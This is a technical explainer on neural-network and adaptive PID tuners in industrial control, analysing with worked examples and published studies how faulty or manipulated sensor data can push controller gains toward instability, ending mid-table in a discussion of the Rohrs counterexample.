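# Neural-network-tuned PID controllers and manipulated sensor data

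## PID loops and neural networks that tune them

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller uses a short calculation to hold a physical quantity, such as temperature, speed or liquid level, at a chosen value. Three numbers, called gains, determine how it behaves. Engineers have traditionally set the gains by hand or by formula, but a growing body of research uses neural networks or other learning methods to calculate them from measurements of the process. Like every PID controller, these controllers use sensor readings to correct the process, but they also use them to set their gains, so false readings can lead to gains that make the process oscillate or go out of control.

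PID controllers run most of industry's automatic control loops. Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, put their share in process control at over 95 percent. Van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig, in *Artificial intelligence based learning methods for the automatic tuning* (2026), cite findings that up to 66 percent of control loops work below their potential and that operators run about a third by hand. Better tuning is therefore worth money, but few people have the skill to do it.

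### The loop and its gains

In a heated room, a sensor measures the air temperature, and a controller compares it with the temperature the occupants want and adjusts a valve that supplies hot water to the radiator. The room, radiator and valve together are the plant, the physical process under control. The desired temperature is the setpoint, and the setpoint minus the measurement is the error. Engineers call this a closed loop because the valve affects the measured temperature, which in turn affects the valve. The controller's only information about the room comes from the sensor, so if the sensor reads half a degree low, a loop that is working properly will hold the room half a degree too warm, and the error inside the controller will be zero.

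A loop is stable if it returns to rest after a disturbance, such as someone opening a window. In an unstable loop, each swing is larger than the last, until the valve alternates between fully open and fully shut. For a given plant, the gains determine whether the loop is stable, and the combinations of gains that make it stable are the plant's stable gain set.

A digital controller repeats one calculation at a fixed interval $\Delta t$. At sample $k$, with error $e_k$, it sends the actuator (here the valve) the command

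$$u_k = K_p\, e_k + K_i\, \Delta t \sum_{j=0}^{k} e_j + K_d\, \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

The proportional gain $K_p$ acts on the present error. Alone, it cannot eliminate that error, because a valve that opens only in proportion to the error needs some error to stay open. If fully opening the valve eventually warms the room by $K$ degrees, a disturbance that would shift the room's temperature by $\Delta$ degrees without control leaves a permanent offset of $\Delta/(1+K K_p)$. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated a room with $K K_p = 8$. When the outdoor temperature fell by 3 degrees, the room stayed 0.33 degrees too cold. Raising $K_p$ shrinks the offset but brings the loop closer to instability.

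The integral gain $K_i$ acts on the accumulated error, which keeps growing as long as any error remains, and so it removes the offset. A second simulation in the same review used a proportional gain of 0.75 per degree and an integral time of 24 minutes, so a steady error of 0.2 degrees opens the valve by 15 percent of its travel at once and by another 15 percent for every 24 minutes it lasts. When the simulated loop stayed active through an eight-hour night shutdown, the integral accumulated errors that the valve could not correct. After the restart, this accumulated error kept the valve fully open, and the room temperature overshot by more than 6 degrees. A standard correction to the integral cut the overshoot to less than half a degree.

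The derivative gain $K_d$ acts on the error's rate of change and damps the response. The controller calculates that rate by dividing the difference between two successive errors by a small time interval, which also magnifies any jitter in the measurements. Building technicians mostly leave $K_d$ at zero, since rooms respond slowly and the derivative term makes tuning harder.

Setting the gains has always required measurements. A building technician typically raises the proportional gain until the loop begins to oscillate, then reduces it to about half that value. The Ziegler–Nichols rule, a textbook method more than seventy years old, uses two measurements from the same kind of test, the gain $K_u$ at which the oscillation neither grows nor dies away and the oscillation's period $P_u$. It then sets $K_p = 0.6K_u$, the integral time $K_p/K_i$ to $P_u/2$ and the derivative time $K_d/K_p$ to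 $P_u/8$. An error in either measurement therefore causes an error in the gains. Learning methods also depend on measurements, but they use much more data, and often no person looks at the gains before the loop uses them.

### Three ways to attach a tuner

The tuner is the method, learned or not, that chooses the gains from data. It can set them once, adjust them from time to time, or change them at every sample. The timing greatly affects what false data can do.

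Van Niekerk and colleagues argue for tuning a PID controller once. Their tuner tries a set of candidate gains on the plant, steps the setpoint, and records the errors and the actuator's movements. It then computes a cost, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared changes in the actuator command, and uses it to pick the next candidate. When the search ends, the engineers disconnect the tuner and the PID controller runs alone. They compared three search methods on an ore-milling circuit with three interacting loops: a method that imitates a swarm, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of the cost to the trials made so far. The final costs were within 0.3 percent of one another, and the review favours Bayesian optimisation because it needs the fewest trials on the plant.

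Bayesian optimisation also assumes that each measured cost is the true cost plus random noise with an average of zero. This is a fair description of a sensor that has not been tampered with, but deliberate errors need not average to zero, and a tuner built on this assumption has no basis for detecting them.

A network can also supply gains without running the loop. In *Adaptive PID Control for Robotic Systems via Hierarchical Meta-Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Yu (2025) start with a network that takes ten physical features of a robot, including its mass, link lengths and friction, and outputs gains for the joints. The network was trained beforehand on 232 virtual robots, using good gains that an optimiser had found for each one. It receives no live measurements, so false data could enter only through the robot's description or the training examples.

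An occasional tuner stays connected to the plant. It gathers the loop's response over a stretch of many samples, an episode, and then corrects the gains. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write the correction as

$$\mathbf{K}_{j+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{K}}\left(\mathbf{K}_j + \mathbf{a}_j\right),$$

where $\mathbf{K}_j$ holds the gains during episode $j$, $\mathbf{a}_j$ is the change the tuner proposes, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{K}}$ moves the result back inside a set of permitted gains if it has strayed outside. With reinforcement learning, the score for an episode is the accumulated error with a minus sign, weighted so that errors late in the episode count most. If the tuner goes on learning in service, the episode that supplies the next gains is also training material. One false record can then affect both the next correction and the tuner's later habits.

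Some commercial controllers are retuned without a neural network. Johnson Controls' *Pattern Recognition Adaptive Control (PRAC+) Overview* (2022) describes a tuner for building controllers that examines the loop's output and response while the PID controller is active, and adjusts the proportional and integral settings. The tuner slows the loop if the response oscillates strongly, and speeds it up if the response is small and the error large. Both rules treat the measured response as the real one. The manual calls this continuous adaptation, but any algorithm needs many samples to recognise an oscillation, so in practice the gains change on the timescale of the loop's responses.

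### Networks that change the gains at every sample

*Interpretable PID Parameter Tuning for Control Engineering using General Dynamic Neural Networks* (Günther, Reichensdörfer and colleagues, 2019) describes an older, minimal version of this arrangement, with a network of only nine neurons. The network reads the plant's output and the error, and outputs all three gains every 0.01 seconds. The ideal gains for each instant are unknown, so the researchers had no correct answers to train the network on. Instead, they nudged each of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), computed the effect on a simulated plant, and shifted the weights to reduce the squared error. The training data came from the plants' equations, with 35,000 samples for each plant and no noise or disturbances. After training, the network stopped learning, but the gains still changed with every new measurement,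 so a false reading can change a tuner's gains even when the tuner is not learning.

Günther and colleagues tested the network on four simulated plants, each with and without sensor noise and with and without a disturbance. By their count, it beat a PID controller with fixed gains in 15 of the 16 cases. They enlarged each disturbance until only one controller could still stabilise the plant, so a large gap between the two was almost guaranteed in those cases. On an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a moving cart, the average error under disturbance was 0.09 for the network and 140 for the fixed controller. With neither noise nor disturbance, the errors were 0.034 and 0.035.

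They also checked, for a chaotic loop of heated fluid, whether the gains at each moment would give a stable control loop if held fixed. The gains at the start, during settling and after the disturbance would not, although the system did come to rest. The check used a simplified model that holds only near the resting state, so it proves little about the plant far from that state. It does show that a healthy tuner can pass through gains that a standard analysis would reject, which makes it harder to treat such gains as a sign of trouble.

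Standard stability analysis treats the gains as constants. If they depend on the measurements, the loop becomes nonlinear, which van Niekerk and colleagues give as a reason to avoid continual adaptation. In the PID law above, $K_i$ multiplies the whole accumulated error, so changing it can move the valve even when the room is at its setpoint. If the integral term alone is holding the valve half open, a tuner that raises $K_i$ by 20 percent opens the valve to 60 percent. Controllers that compute only the change in the command at each sample avoid this particular jump, because a new gain applies only to new errors.

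Newer designs put the learning in different places. In the one by Ito and Wasa (2025), in *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, the network does not output gains. It predicts the plant's state a moment ahead from the present state and the command. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{phys}},$$

where the first term measures disagreement with recorded behaviour, the second measures disagreement with the known physical equations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. During operation an optimiser takes the latest measured state, searches for the gains that give the smallest predicted error and control effort over the coming steps, applies the first set, and begins again at the next sample. Measurements thus enter by two routes, through the records behind the network and as the starting point of every search. The physics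 term may limit how far corrupted records can bend the model. Ito and Wasa introduced it to cope with scarce data, however, and any protection would depend on $\lambda$ and on how good the equations are.

Ma and Zhang use reinforcement learning throughout. Their tuner takes the setpoint, the plant's output and whatever is known of the plant's dynamics, and sets the proportional gain and the integral and derivative times. During training, a model of the plant predicts several steps ahead and the score is averaged over those steps, so the tuner learns from the likely later effects of its gains as well as the immediate result. Ma and Zhang found that abrupt gain changes were a problem, so the controller applies a weighted average of the tuner's most recent choices. Averaging softens the effect of an isolated odd reading, but a persistent sensor bias would still affect the gains.

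Wu and Yu combine two of the arrangements. Their first network supplies the starting gains. A reinforcement-learning tuner then reads joint positions, speeds, tracking errors and the current gains, and changes the proportional and derivative gains by up to 20 percent at each step. The update rule alone doesn't cap the total change, so four full increases in a row would double a gain.

The benefit of this second stage varied sharply by robot. On a robot arm it reduced the average tracking error by 16.6 percent, mostly by improving a heavily loaded joint whose error fell from 12.36 to 2.42 degrees. On a four-legged robot it made no improvement, which Wu and Yu attribute to starting gains that were already uniformly good. If the designer is worried about sensors, I would give that null result more weight than its place in the paper suggests, because switching off the live tuner on such a robot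 loses no accuracy and removes one way for the measurements to affect the gains.

### What a tuner is not

Some researchers replace the PID controller with a network that turns measurements directly into actuator commands, which leaves no gains to inspect or limit. Van Niekerk and colleagues advise against this for industrial plants because engineers find such controllers hard to interpret and troubleshoot. Keeping the PID law leaves three gains per loop that a person or a program can check. It also limits the damage a bad tuner can do to what bad PID gains can cause, though that includes destabilising the plant.

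Classical gain scheduling more closely resembles neural-network tuning. An engineer works out gains in advance for a range of operating conditions, and a measured variable such as flow or airspeed selects among them. Ito and Wasa distinguish scheduling, which handles variations the designer can predict, from adaptive control, which handles those the designer cannot. For false data, it matters more that an engineer has approved every set of gains in a schedule, even though a false reading can select the wrong set. The trained network of Günther and colleagues is in effect a schedule too, since its weights are fixed and recent measurements determine its gains, but nobody has reviewed the full set of gains it can produce.

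### What is in use

Self-tuning loops have been used in buildings for decades. *Field and Laboratory Results for a New Pattern Recognition Adaptive Controller* (1997) lists offices, schools, hospitals and large sports stadiums among the places where PRAC, the forerunner of the current Johnson Controls product, had tuned heating and ventilation equipment. A list of successes and a manufacturer's manual show that the technique is in use, but they are poor evidence of how often it performs badly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that adaptive and self-tuning controllers have not been widely used in heating, ventilation and air-conditioning.

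Reinforcement learning has made less progress toward practical use. A survey by Wang and Hong, cited in the same review, found that only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had used it in a real building. That figure includes systems that choose temperatures or control equipment directly, so systems that tune gains can account for only part of it. In another survey cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, only seven studies (14 percent) reported more than twelve months of continuous operation in a real building, and none reported more than twenty-four.

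Outside buildings, the closest thing to field evidence for learned tuners comes from laboratories. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning tuner that Lawrence and colleagues ran on a two-tank laboratory process in 2022. Günther and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks that change the gains at every sample had not yet been used in a real application, which they blamed on engineers' inability to see why a network produced the gains it did. The later designs add little evidence from real applications. Ito and Wasa evaluated theirs in simulation, on a two-jointed arm and on a mass attached to a spring and damper. Ma and Zhang trained theirs in simulation and also report flight-control experiments for an unmanned aircraft, but these are still quite different from running a plant for years with little supervision.

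In the published literature, the tuners in ordinary service are conventional algorithms that run once or occasionally, while neural networks that adjust the gains a hundred times a second remain research designs. The literature may understate the use of neural tuners, because companies do not publish everything that runs in their plants.

### The argument in four premises

The case that manipulated measurements could turn a tuner into a hazard has four premises:

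1. The gains depend on measured data.
2. Someone can alter that data slightly.
3. A slight alteration can produce harmful gains.
4. Existing alarms do not react in time.

The conclusion follows only if all four hold. The first holds by design for every tuner that works from the loop's own response. Whether the second holds depends on the arrangement. Data poisoning means altering the recorded data from which a controller gets its gains, and it can work against any of the three. Run-time manipulation means altering measurements or gains while the loop is operating. Someone who can write to the controller can change the gains directly, with or without a tuner, but false measurements can change them only if a tuner is still connected.

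Anyone who can falsify a sensor can already mislead an ordinary PID controller, as the half-degree error in the heated room shows. The tuner therefore adds to the danger only if the same alteration does more harm through the gains than it does directly, or does it less visibly. With fixed gains, a small constant error in the reading shifts the room's temperature by a small constant amount. With a tuner, the same error could destabilize the loop if it moved the gains out of the stable gain set.

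The third premise concerns whether it can. That depends on how sharply the tuner's output changes with its input and how far the normal gains are from making the loop unstable. Scoring only the size of the error favors gains closer to that limit, since higher gains usually mean smaller errors until the loop begins to swing. A penalty on actuator movement, like the one in the milling study, favors lower gains.

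The fourth premise concerns whether the alarm comes in time. Bad gains may do no visible harm until a disturbance arrives, and how fast the harm then develops depends on the plant. A room takes minutes to drift out of its comfortable range, whereas an inverted pendulum can fall in about a second. If the plant has a fallback controller (a fixed, previously verified one that takes over when the tuned one misbehaves), the alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to recover the plant.

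## How wrong gains make a loop unstable

### Delay and overcorrection

A controller can only correct an error it has already measured. Suppose a heater warms water flowing through a pipe, and the water takes two seconds to reach a thermometer downstream. Engineers call this delay the dead time. If the water is too cold, the controller turns the heater up. For two seconds the thermometer shows no improvement, so the controller keeps adding heat. When the warmer water arrives, the heater is already too high, and the controller has to cut it back, again two seconds late.

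With low gains, each overcorrection is smaller than the error before it, and the swings die away. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on feedback, a loop becomes unstable when the overcorrection becomes larger than the original error.

The effect of a delay depends on the period of the swing. A controller pushes against the error, so a prompt correction opposes the swing. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the swing and reinforces it. A dead time of two seconds is only a thirtieth of a one-minute swing and does little harm. It is a quarter of an eight-second swing, and the plant's own slow response can add the other quarter needed to delay the correction by half a cycle.

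Several slow stages in series can have the same effect as a pipe's delay. An MIT OpenCourseWare example has three identical slow stages in series and no dead time. The loop is stable while its loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a steady signal, is below 8. At 8 the output swings steadily, and at 64 the swings grow. For tuning purposes, *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning* (Skogestad and Grimholt, 2012) combines such stages into one effective delay. This is the sum of the true dead time, half of the largest lag that the model leaves out, all the smaller lags, and half the controller's sampling interval. Sensor lag counts too, so a heavier filter on a thermometer lowers the gains that the loop can tolerate.

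### The stable gain set and the two margins

Engineers can calculate the stable gain set for a plant whose behaviour is known. *Stability of PID-Controlled Linear Time-Delay Feedback Systems* (2008) derives explicit boundaries for plants of any order with one dead time. *From Stabilizing Regions to Certified Controllers* (Gülgönül, 2026) maps the set for a simple plant under proportional and integral control. On a chart of $K_p$ against $K_i$, the stable gains fill a bounded region that shrinks toward zero as the dead time grows. If derivative action is added to a plant of this kind, $K_d$ times the plant's gain must also stay below the plant's time constant. At that limit, infinitely many oscillations at ever higher frequencies stop dying away.

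These calculations describe a model, and the real equipment may tolerate a narrower range of gains. *Analysis and Design of Strongly Stabilizing PID Controllers for Time-Delay Systems* (Appeltans, Niculescu and Michiels, 2020) shows that some gains that stabilize the modeled loop no longer do so after arbitrarily small changes, such as adding a tiny delay left out of the model or approximating the derivative digitally. A program that checks a tuner's gains against a calculated stable set can therefore approve gains that make the real loop unstable.

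Two numbers describe how far a working loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's total amplification can grow before it becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the gain margin as the largest $\mu$ for which one fixed controller stabilises the original plant multiplied by any factor $\alpha$ with $1 \le \alpha < \mu$. Lecture slides from LTH (2018), Lund University's engineering faculty, give a rule of thumb of more than 2 for the gain margin and more than 45 degrees for the phase margin. Skogestad and Grimholt cite looser minimums of 1.7 and 30 degrees.

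This definition covers only increases in gain. A plant that runs away without control, such as an inverted pendulum, also needs a minimum gain, and Mao and colleagues warn that a design with the largest possible upward margin can put the gain right at that minimum. Some unstable plants allow only a small margin, however good the tuner. For a plant with the transfer function $(s-z)/(s-p)$, where $p$ is the rate at which the plant runs away and $z$ describes a tendency to react in the wrong direction, no proportional-integral controller can achieve a gain margin above the larger of $z/p$ and $p/z$. If $z$ is twice $p$, the best possible margin is 2.

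### A worked example

Skogestad, in *PID tuning using the SIMC rule*, uses a plant that suits the heated pipe. With time in seconds, the measured output $y$ follows the command $u$ according to

$$10\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -y(t) + u(t-2).$$

If the command rises by one unit, the output stays constant for 2 seconds, covers 63 percent of its eventual change in the next 10, and settles one unit higher. The plant therefore has a gain $k=1$, a time constant $\tau=10$ s and a dead time $\theta=2$ s, and an engineer or a tuner can determine all three from a recording of this test.

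The SIMC rule turns those readings into a proportional gain and an integral time $T_i = K_p/K_i$:

$$K_p = \frac{\tau}{k(\tau_c+\theta)}, \qquad T_i = \min\{\tau,\ 4(\tau_c+\theta)\}.$$

The designer chooses only $\tau_c$, the desired closed-loop time constant. For tight control, Skogestad recommends setting it equal to the dead time, which gives $K_p = 10/(2+2) = 2.5$ and $T_i = 10$ s. After a setpoint change, the output overshoots by about 4 percent.

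To find the gain margin, follow a sine wave of angular frequency $\omega$ once around the loop. The plant's time constant shrinks and delays the wave, but an integral time equal to that time constant exactly cancels both effects. What remains is an amplification of $K_p k/(\tau\omega)$ and a lag of 90 degrees plus the dead time's share, $\theta\omega$ radians. The total lag reaches half a cycle when

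$$\theta\omega = \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi}{4} \approx 0.785 \text{ rad/s},$$

which is a swing with a period of 8 seconds. At that frequency the amplification is $2.5/(10 \times 0.785) = 0.318$, so the wave returns at about a third of its size and dies out. The gain margin is $1/0.318 = 3.14$. The loop becomes unstable when $K_p$ exceeds $2.5 \times 3.14 = 7.85$.

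The 3.14 is $\pi$. Substituting the rule's formula for $K_p$ removes the plant's parameters from the calculation, so every plant of this type gets the same margin as long as the rule sets $T_i=\tau$ and the readings are correct.

The phase margin is measured at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size, 0.25 radians per second. The lag at that frequency is 90 degrees plus 0.5 radians, or 118.6 degrees in total, which leaves a margin of 61.4 of the 180 degrees. One cycle lasts about 25 seconds, so the margin equals 4.3 seconds of extra delay. The true dead time could grow from 2 seconds to almost 6.3 before the loop became unstable.

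### Two errors that multiply

Now suppose the plant stays the same and the tuner estimates its time constant correctly, but wrongly estimates its gain as 0.55, its dead time as 1.1 seconds, or both.

| Gain and dead time the tuner uses | $K_p$ | $T_i$ | Limit on $K_p$ | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 s (correct) | 2.50 | 10 s | 7.85 | 3.14 |
| 0.55 and 2 s | 4.55 | 10 s | 7.85 | 1.73 |
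| 1 and 1.1 s | 4.55 | 8.8 s | 7.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.55 and 1.1 s | 8.26 | 8.8 s | 7.75 | 0.94 (unstable) |

Either error alone leaves the loop stable, but with a margin below the Lund rule of thumb. Together they make it unstable. The tuning rule divides by the product of gain and dead time, so two errors of a factor of 1.82 raise the controller gain by a factor of 3.31, more than the 3.14 the loop can tolerate. The shorter dead time also reduces the integral time to 8.8 seconds, which lowers the limit slightly, but the controller gain of 8.26 would exceed even the original limit of 7.85. Each swing would then be about 20 percent larger than the one 8 seconds before it, and the oscillation would double roughly every half minute.

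Checking each gain separately would not reliably catch this bad tuning, which has a $K_p$ of 8.26 and a $K_i$ of 0.94 instead of the correct 2.5 and 0.25. On this plant, the loop is just stable with a $K_p$ of 8.26 if $K_i$ stays at 0.25, and it is stable with a $K_i$ of 0.94 if $K_p$ stays at 2.5, but it is unstable with both wrong values. A check therefore has to test the gains together. If a designer limits each gain separately instead, every combination within the limits has to be stable.

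In the same example, a constant sensor offset does not change the estimated plant gain, because the tuner computes the gain from the difference between two readings. A sensor that always shows 55 percent of the true change will give a gain estimate of 0.55, but it also shrinks every reading during operation. The two effects cancel in the loop's total amplification, so the loop keeps its stability margin but settles at the wrong temperature. Instability requires a mismatch between the data used for tuning and the loop's later behavior, as happens if someone tunes the loop with a faulty sensor and then replaces the sensor without retuning.

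A tuner based on the SIMC rule destabilises this plant only if its readings of two quantities are both wrong by almost half. If both readings are 5 percent too low, $K_p$ rises only to 2.77. A slight alteration could destabilise the loop only if the tuner reacted much more sharply than this formula does, or if the loop started much closer to its stability limit.

### How sharply a network reacts

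A network's sensitivity is the largest change in its gains per unit change in its input. If the network turns an input $x$ into gains $K(x)$, its sensitivity over the permitted inputs is

$$S = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert K(x)-K(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

If the neural network has Lipschitz constant $S$, an input error of size $\delta$ can move the gains by at most $S\delta$. The error therefore cannot move them to unstable values as long as $S\delta < d$, where $d$ is the distance from the error-free gains to the nearest unstable gains.

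In the worked example, hold the integral time at 10 seconds and let a network choose only $K_p$. The distance to the limit is $7.85-2.5=5.35$. If the inputs are scaled so that their normal range has length one, and false data can shift them by at most 0.05, the loop stays stable when

$$S < \frac{5.35}{0.05} \approx 107.$$

Under that limit, the loop can come arbitrarily close to instability. A gain margin of at least 2 requires $K_p$ below 3.93, which lowers the permitted sensitivity to about 29.

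The SIMC rule passes either test easily. With each reading expressed as a fraction of its true value, $K_p$ changes by 2.5 per unit change in either reading near the correct settings. At the misread values the slope is about 15, six times as steep, because the rule divides by numbers that have become small. An engineer using only the slope at the correct settings would predict a $K_p$ of 4.75 for the pair of errors in the table, but the actual value is 8.26. The test must therefore use the worst-case sensitivity over all inputs that the false data could produce, rather than an average or the value at one operating point.

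This is easy to calculate for a formula. It is harder for a network, because training rewards small control errors but does not in itself keep the slope low. An upper bound is easy to obtain if the network has no internal feedback and its neurons use the common $\tanh$ function. Because the slope of $\tanh$ never exceeds one, the network can stretch a change in its input by at most the product of the maximum stretch of each layer. With three layers that each stretch by up to 5, the bound is 125, which is too high to pass the test. The actual sensitivity may be far lower, because the layers rarely all stretch in the same direction, so a network that fails the test on this bound may still be safe.

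Even when the test succeeds, it covers only one calculation by a network without memory. If each output is a change to the previous gains, as in Wu and Yu's second stage, the test limits only a single step. Many versions of the network that Günther and colleagues tested have internal memory, so an old false reading can affect later gains. A false reading can also affect later inputs, because it changes the gains, which change the plant's behaviour and therefore the next genuine readings. The total input error can then exceed the 0.05 that the false data contributed directly.

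The distance to the edge of the stable set is harder to measure when several gains can change. In the example, starting from $K_p=2.5$ and $K_i=0.25$, the nearest edge is 0.25 away at $K_i=0$, because a negative integral gain makes the loop drift off without returning. Most designers prevent negative gains, which rules out that edge. But a change of 0.25 is trivial for one gain and large for another, so the designer has to scale the gains before a single sensitivity figure is meaningful.

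### Switching among stable gains

All these calculations treat the gains as fixed once the tuner has chosen them. If the tuner keeps changing them, the loop can become unstable even though each set of gains would keep it stable if held constant.

A controller pulls a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track toward a mark with a force of $K_p$ times the cart's distance from the mark, and a derivative gain of 0.2 adds some braking. With $K_p$ fixed at either 1 or 4, the cart swings back and forth across the mark until it comes to rest. When $K_p$ is 1, the cart loses 27 percent of its speed between one pass of the mark and the next. When $K_p$ is 4, it swings faster and loses 15 percent between passes.

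If a tuner uses a gain of 1 while the cart moves away from the mark and 4 while it returns, the weak pull lets the cart travel far out and the strong pull brings it back hard. Each time the cart passes the mark, it is moving 59 percent faster than the time before, so after five passes it is moving about ten times as fast as at the start. Using the strong gain on the way out and the weak one on the way back would stop the cart sooner than keeping the gain fixed at either value.

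The swings grow because changing the gain can add stored energy. A controller with a fixed $K_p$ acts like a spring, and the total energy of cart and spring, $\tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12 K_p x^2$, can only fall. Raising $K_p$ from 1 to 4 when the cart is at its farthest point immediately quadruples the energy in the spring. Standard analysis shows that energy falls under each gain, but it defines energy differently for each, and the energy can still rise when the gain changes. Switching is safe if the tuner waits long enough between changes for the swings to die down by more than a switch can add. It is also safe, however often the gains change, if a single energy-like quantity falls under all of them.

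A tuner could produce the harmful pattern without anyone intending it. In the study by Günther and colleagues, on a loop of heated fluid, the network raised the size of its proportional gain when the flow was far from the setpoint and lowered it near the setpoint. If a tuner on the cart did this instantly, the pull at any given distance would be the same on the way out and on the way back, so the changes would add no energy. If the gain changed late, it would still be low on the way out and still high on the way back, which is the harmful pattern. Averaging a tuner's recent outputs, as Ma and Zhang do, makes each change smaller but also later, so it could help or hurt.

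Günther and colleagues checked stability by treating the gains at each moment as constant, and they suggest penalising unstable gains during training. This would help keep the network from choosing gains that are unstable even when held constant. It would not rule out instability caused by switching between gains, because the cart's gains would pass the same check at every moment.

### Instability, resonance and poor tracking

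On a trend chart, a badly tuned loop that is unstable can look much like one that is only sluggish or lightly damped, but the causes and remedies differ.

In an unstable loop, the swings grow until the actuator reaches its limits. Those limits can also cause swings after a large disturbance, even in a loop that is stable near its setpoint. In the simulated loop of heated fluid, the fixed controller at first brought the flow to rest. After a half-second disturbance of the heating, the controller, with the same gains, drove the heater back and forth between its limits of plus and minus 100 watts without settling.

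One large overshoot is weaker evidence of instability. In a simulation from an MIT textbook chapter, a car on cruise control climbs a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. Accumulated error, of the same kind that overheated the simulated room after its night shutdown, later pushes the car well over its set speed before it settles. A stable loop can also make a large temporary excursion, called transient amplification, without its actuator reaching a limit.

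A stable loop can still resonate, meaning that it amplifies disturbances of a particular period. Engineers measure resonance by the sensitivity peak $M_s$, the largest factor by which feedback magnifies a disturbance at any frequency. ($M_s$ describes the loop and is unrelated to the network's sensitivity.) With correct readings, the worked example has an $M_s$ of 1.59, and Skogestad and Grimholt give 2 as a typical upper bound. If the tuner misreads only the plant's gain, as 0.55, the peak rises to about 2.7, for disturbances with a period of around 9 seconds. The loop is still stable and might look normal for weeks, until another machine starts to disturb it at that period.

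Gains that are too low can also cause oscillation. Skogestad describes a common case in loops that control the liquid level in a tank, where the level starts to swing, the operator lowers the controller's gain, and the swings get worse. This happens because a weak proportional gain leaves the integral action poorly damped. Swings with a period shorter than about $\pi$ times the integral time point to excessive gain and delay, while longer periods point to a gain or integral time that is too low. In one plant, engineers traced oscillations in a distillation column to a badly tuned level loop in the column before it. An alteration that makes a tuner more cautious can therefore also make a plant oscillate, and an operator who assumes the gain is too high will make the oscillation worse by lowering it.

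Poor tracking means the loop is stable and well damped but corrects errors too slowly. Gülgönül points out that two controllers in the same stable set can respond completely differently, and that gain and phase margins put no limit on overshoot or settling time. For a plant with a gain of 1, a time constant of 1 second and a dead time of 0.5 seconds, gains of $K_p = 0.90$ and $K_i = 0.85$ settle the output in 2.4 seconds without overshoot, while lower gains in the same set take longer than necessary.

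In the worked example, the loop tracks poorly if the tuner's values for the gain and the dead time are both 1.8 times the true ones. The tuner then sets $K_p$ to 0.77, and the error accumulated after a lasting disturbance is more than three times as large as with correct values. The gain margin rises above 10, so an engineer who looked only at the margin would judge this tuning safer than the correct one.

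## Self-tuning loops that failed without an attacker

Engineers built adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains, decades before neural networks became practical. Some became unstable on ordinary signals, such as a constant setpoint with a small disturbance. Their tuning rules are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easier to see in them than in a neural network how measurements can drive gains to harmful values. Anderson (2005) argues in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that people will trust adaptive control only once such failures are explained and remedied.

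### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 several researchers had proved that their adaptive controllers would keep a plant stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between the command and the output. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) simulated a plant with slightly more lag than the designer knew about.

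The designer assumes a plant with a single lag of one second:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2u.$$

In the simulated plant, the signal also passes through two fast stages with the transfer function $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, which together add about 0.13 seconds of lag.

The controller has two gains instead of a PID controller's three. One multiplies the setpoint $r$ and the other multiplies the measured output $y$, so the command is $u = k_r r + k_y y$. Because $k_y$ is negative, its size, $g=-k_y$, works like a proportional gain. A reference model computes the ideal output $y_M$, which follows a setpoint change with a time constant of a third of a second. The tuner compares the plant with this model and keeps adjusting both gains:

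$$\dot k_r = -r\,e, \qquad \dot k_y = -y\,e, \qquad e = y - y_M.$$

If the output is positive and higher than the model's, for example, $k_y$ falls and the controller pushes the output down harder.

On the assumed plant, every positive $g$ gives a stable loop. On the simulated plant, a standard stability test shows that deviations die away only if

$$31 \times 259 > 229 + 458g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g < 17.0.$$

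The simulations began with $k_r=1.14$ and $g=0.65$, which gave a gain margin of 26. This loop was extremely safe by the rules of thumb for fixed gains.

The drift is easiest to follow with a setpoint of zero and a constant disturbance of 3 added to the output. The model's output is then zero, so the measured output is itself the error $e$. After the first few moments the feedback has reduced it to $3/(1+2g)$, and the tuning rule becomes

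$$\dot g = \left(\frac{3}{1+2g}\right)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so $g$ can only rise. By this equation, it passes 17 after about 800 seconds. In the simulation that Rohrs and colleagues plotted over 1,120 seconds, the output stayed settled for a long time before it diverged. Meanwhile, the measured error shrinks from 1.3 to less than 0.09, so an operator watching only the error would see the loop improving until shortly before it failed.

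A disturbance at the output and a faulty sensor can produce the same readings, so the controller cannot distinguish them. If the sensor reads 3 units too high, the gain drifts in the same way, while the true output settles almost 3 units below the setpoint. In the SIMC example, a constant offset cancelled out of the estimated plant gain, but here the tuner multiplies the readings themselves, so the offset affects the tuning continuously.

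The time a disturbance takes to have a given effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a constant disturbance of 0.3 would need about 22 hours to have the same effect as a disturbance of 3 has in 800 seconds.

Oscillating disturbances also cause drift. If both the measured signal and the error contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product has an average that is usually not zero, and the tuner accumulates it:

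$$\int_0^t (b+c\sin\omega\tau)\,a\sin(\omega\tau+\phi)\,d\tau = \tfrac12\,a c\cos\phi\; t + \text{bounded terms}.$$

The published simulations cover several combinations of setpoint and disturbance.

| Setpoint | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable within 20 s |
| $0.3+2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability in 20 s |
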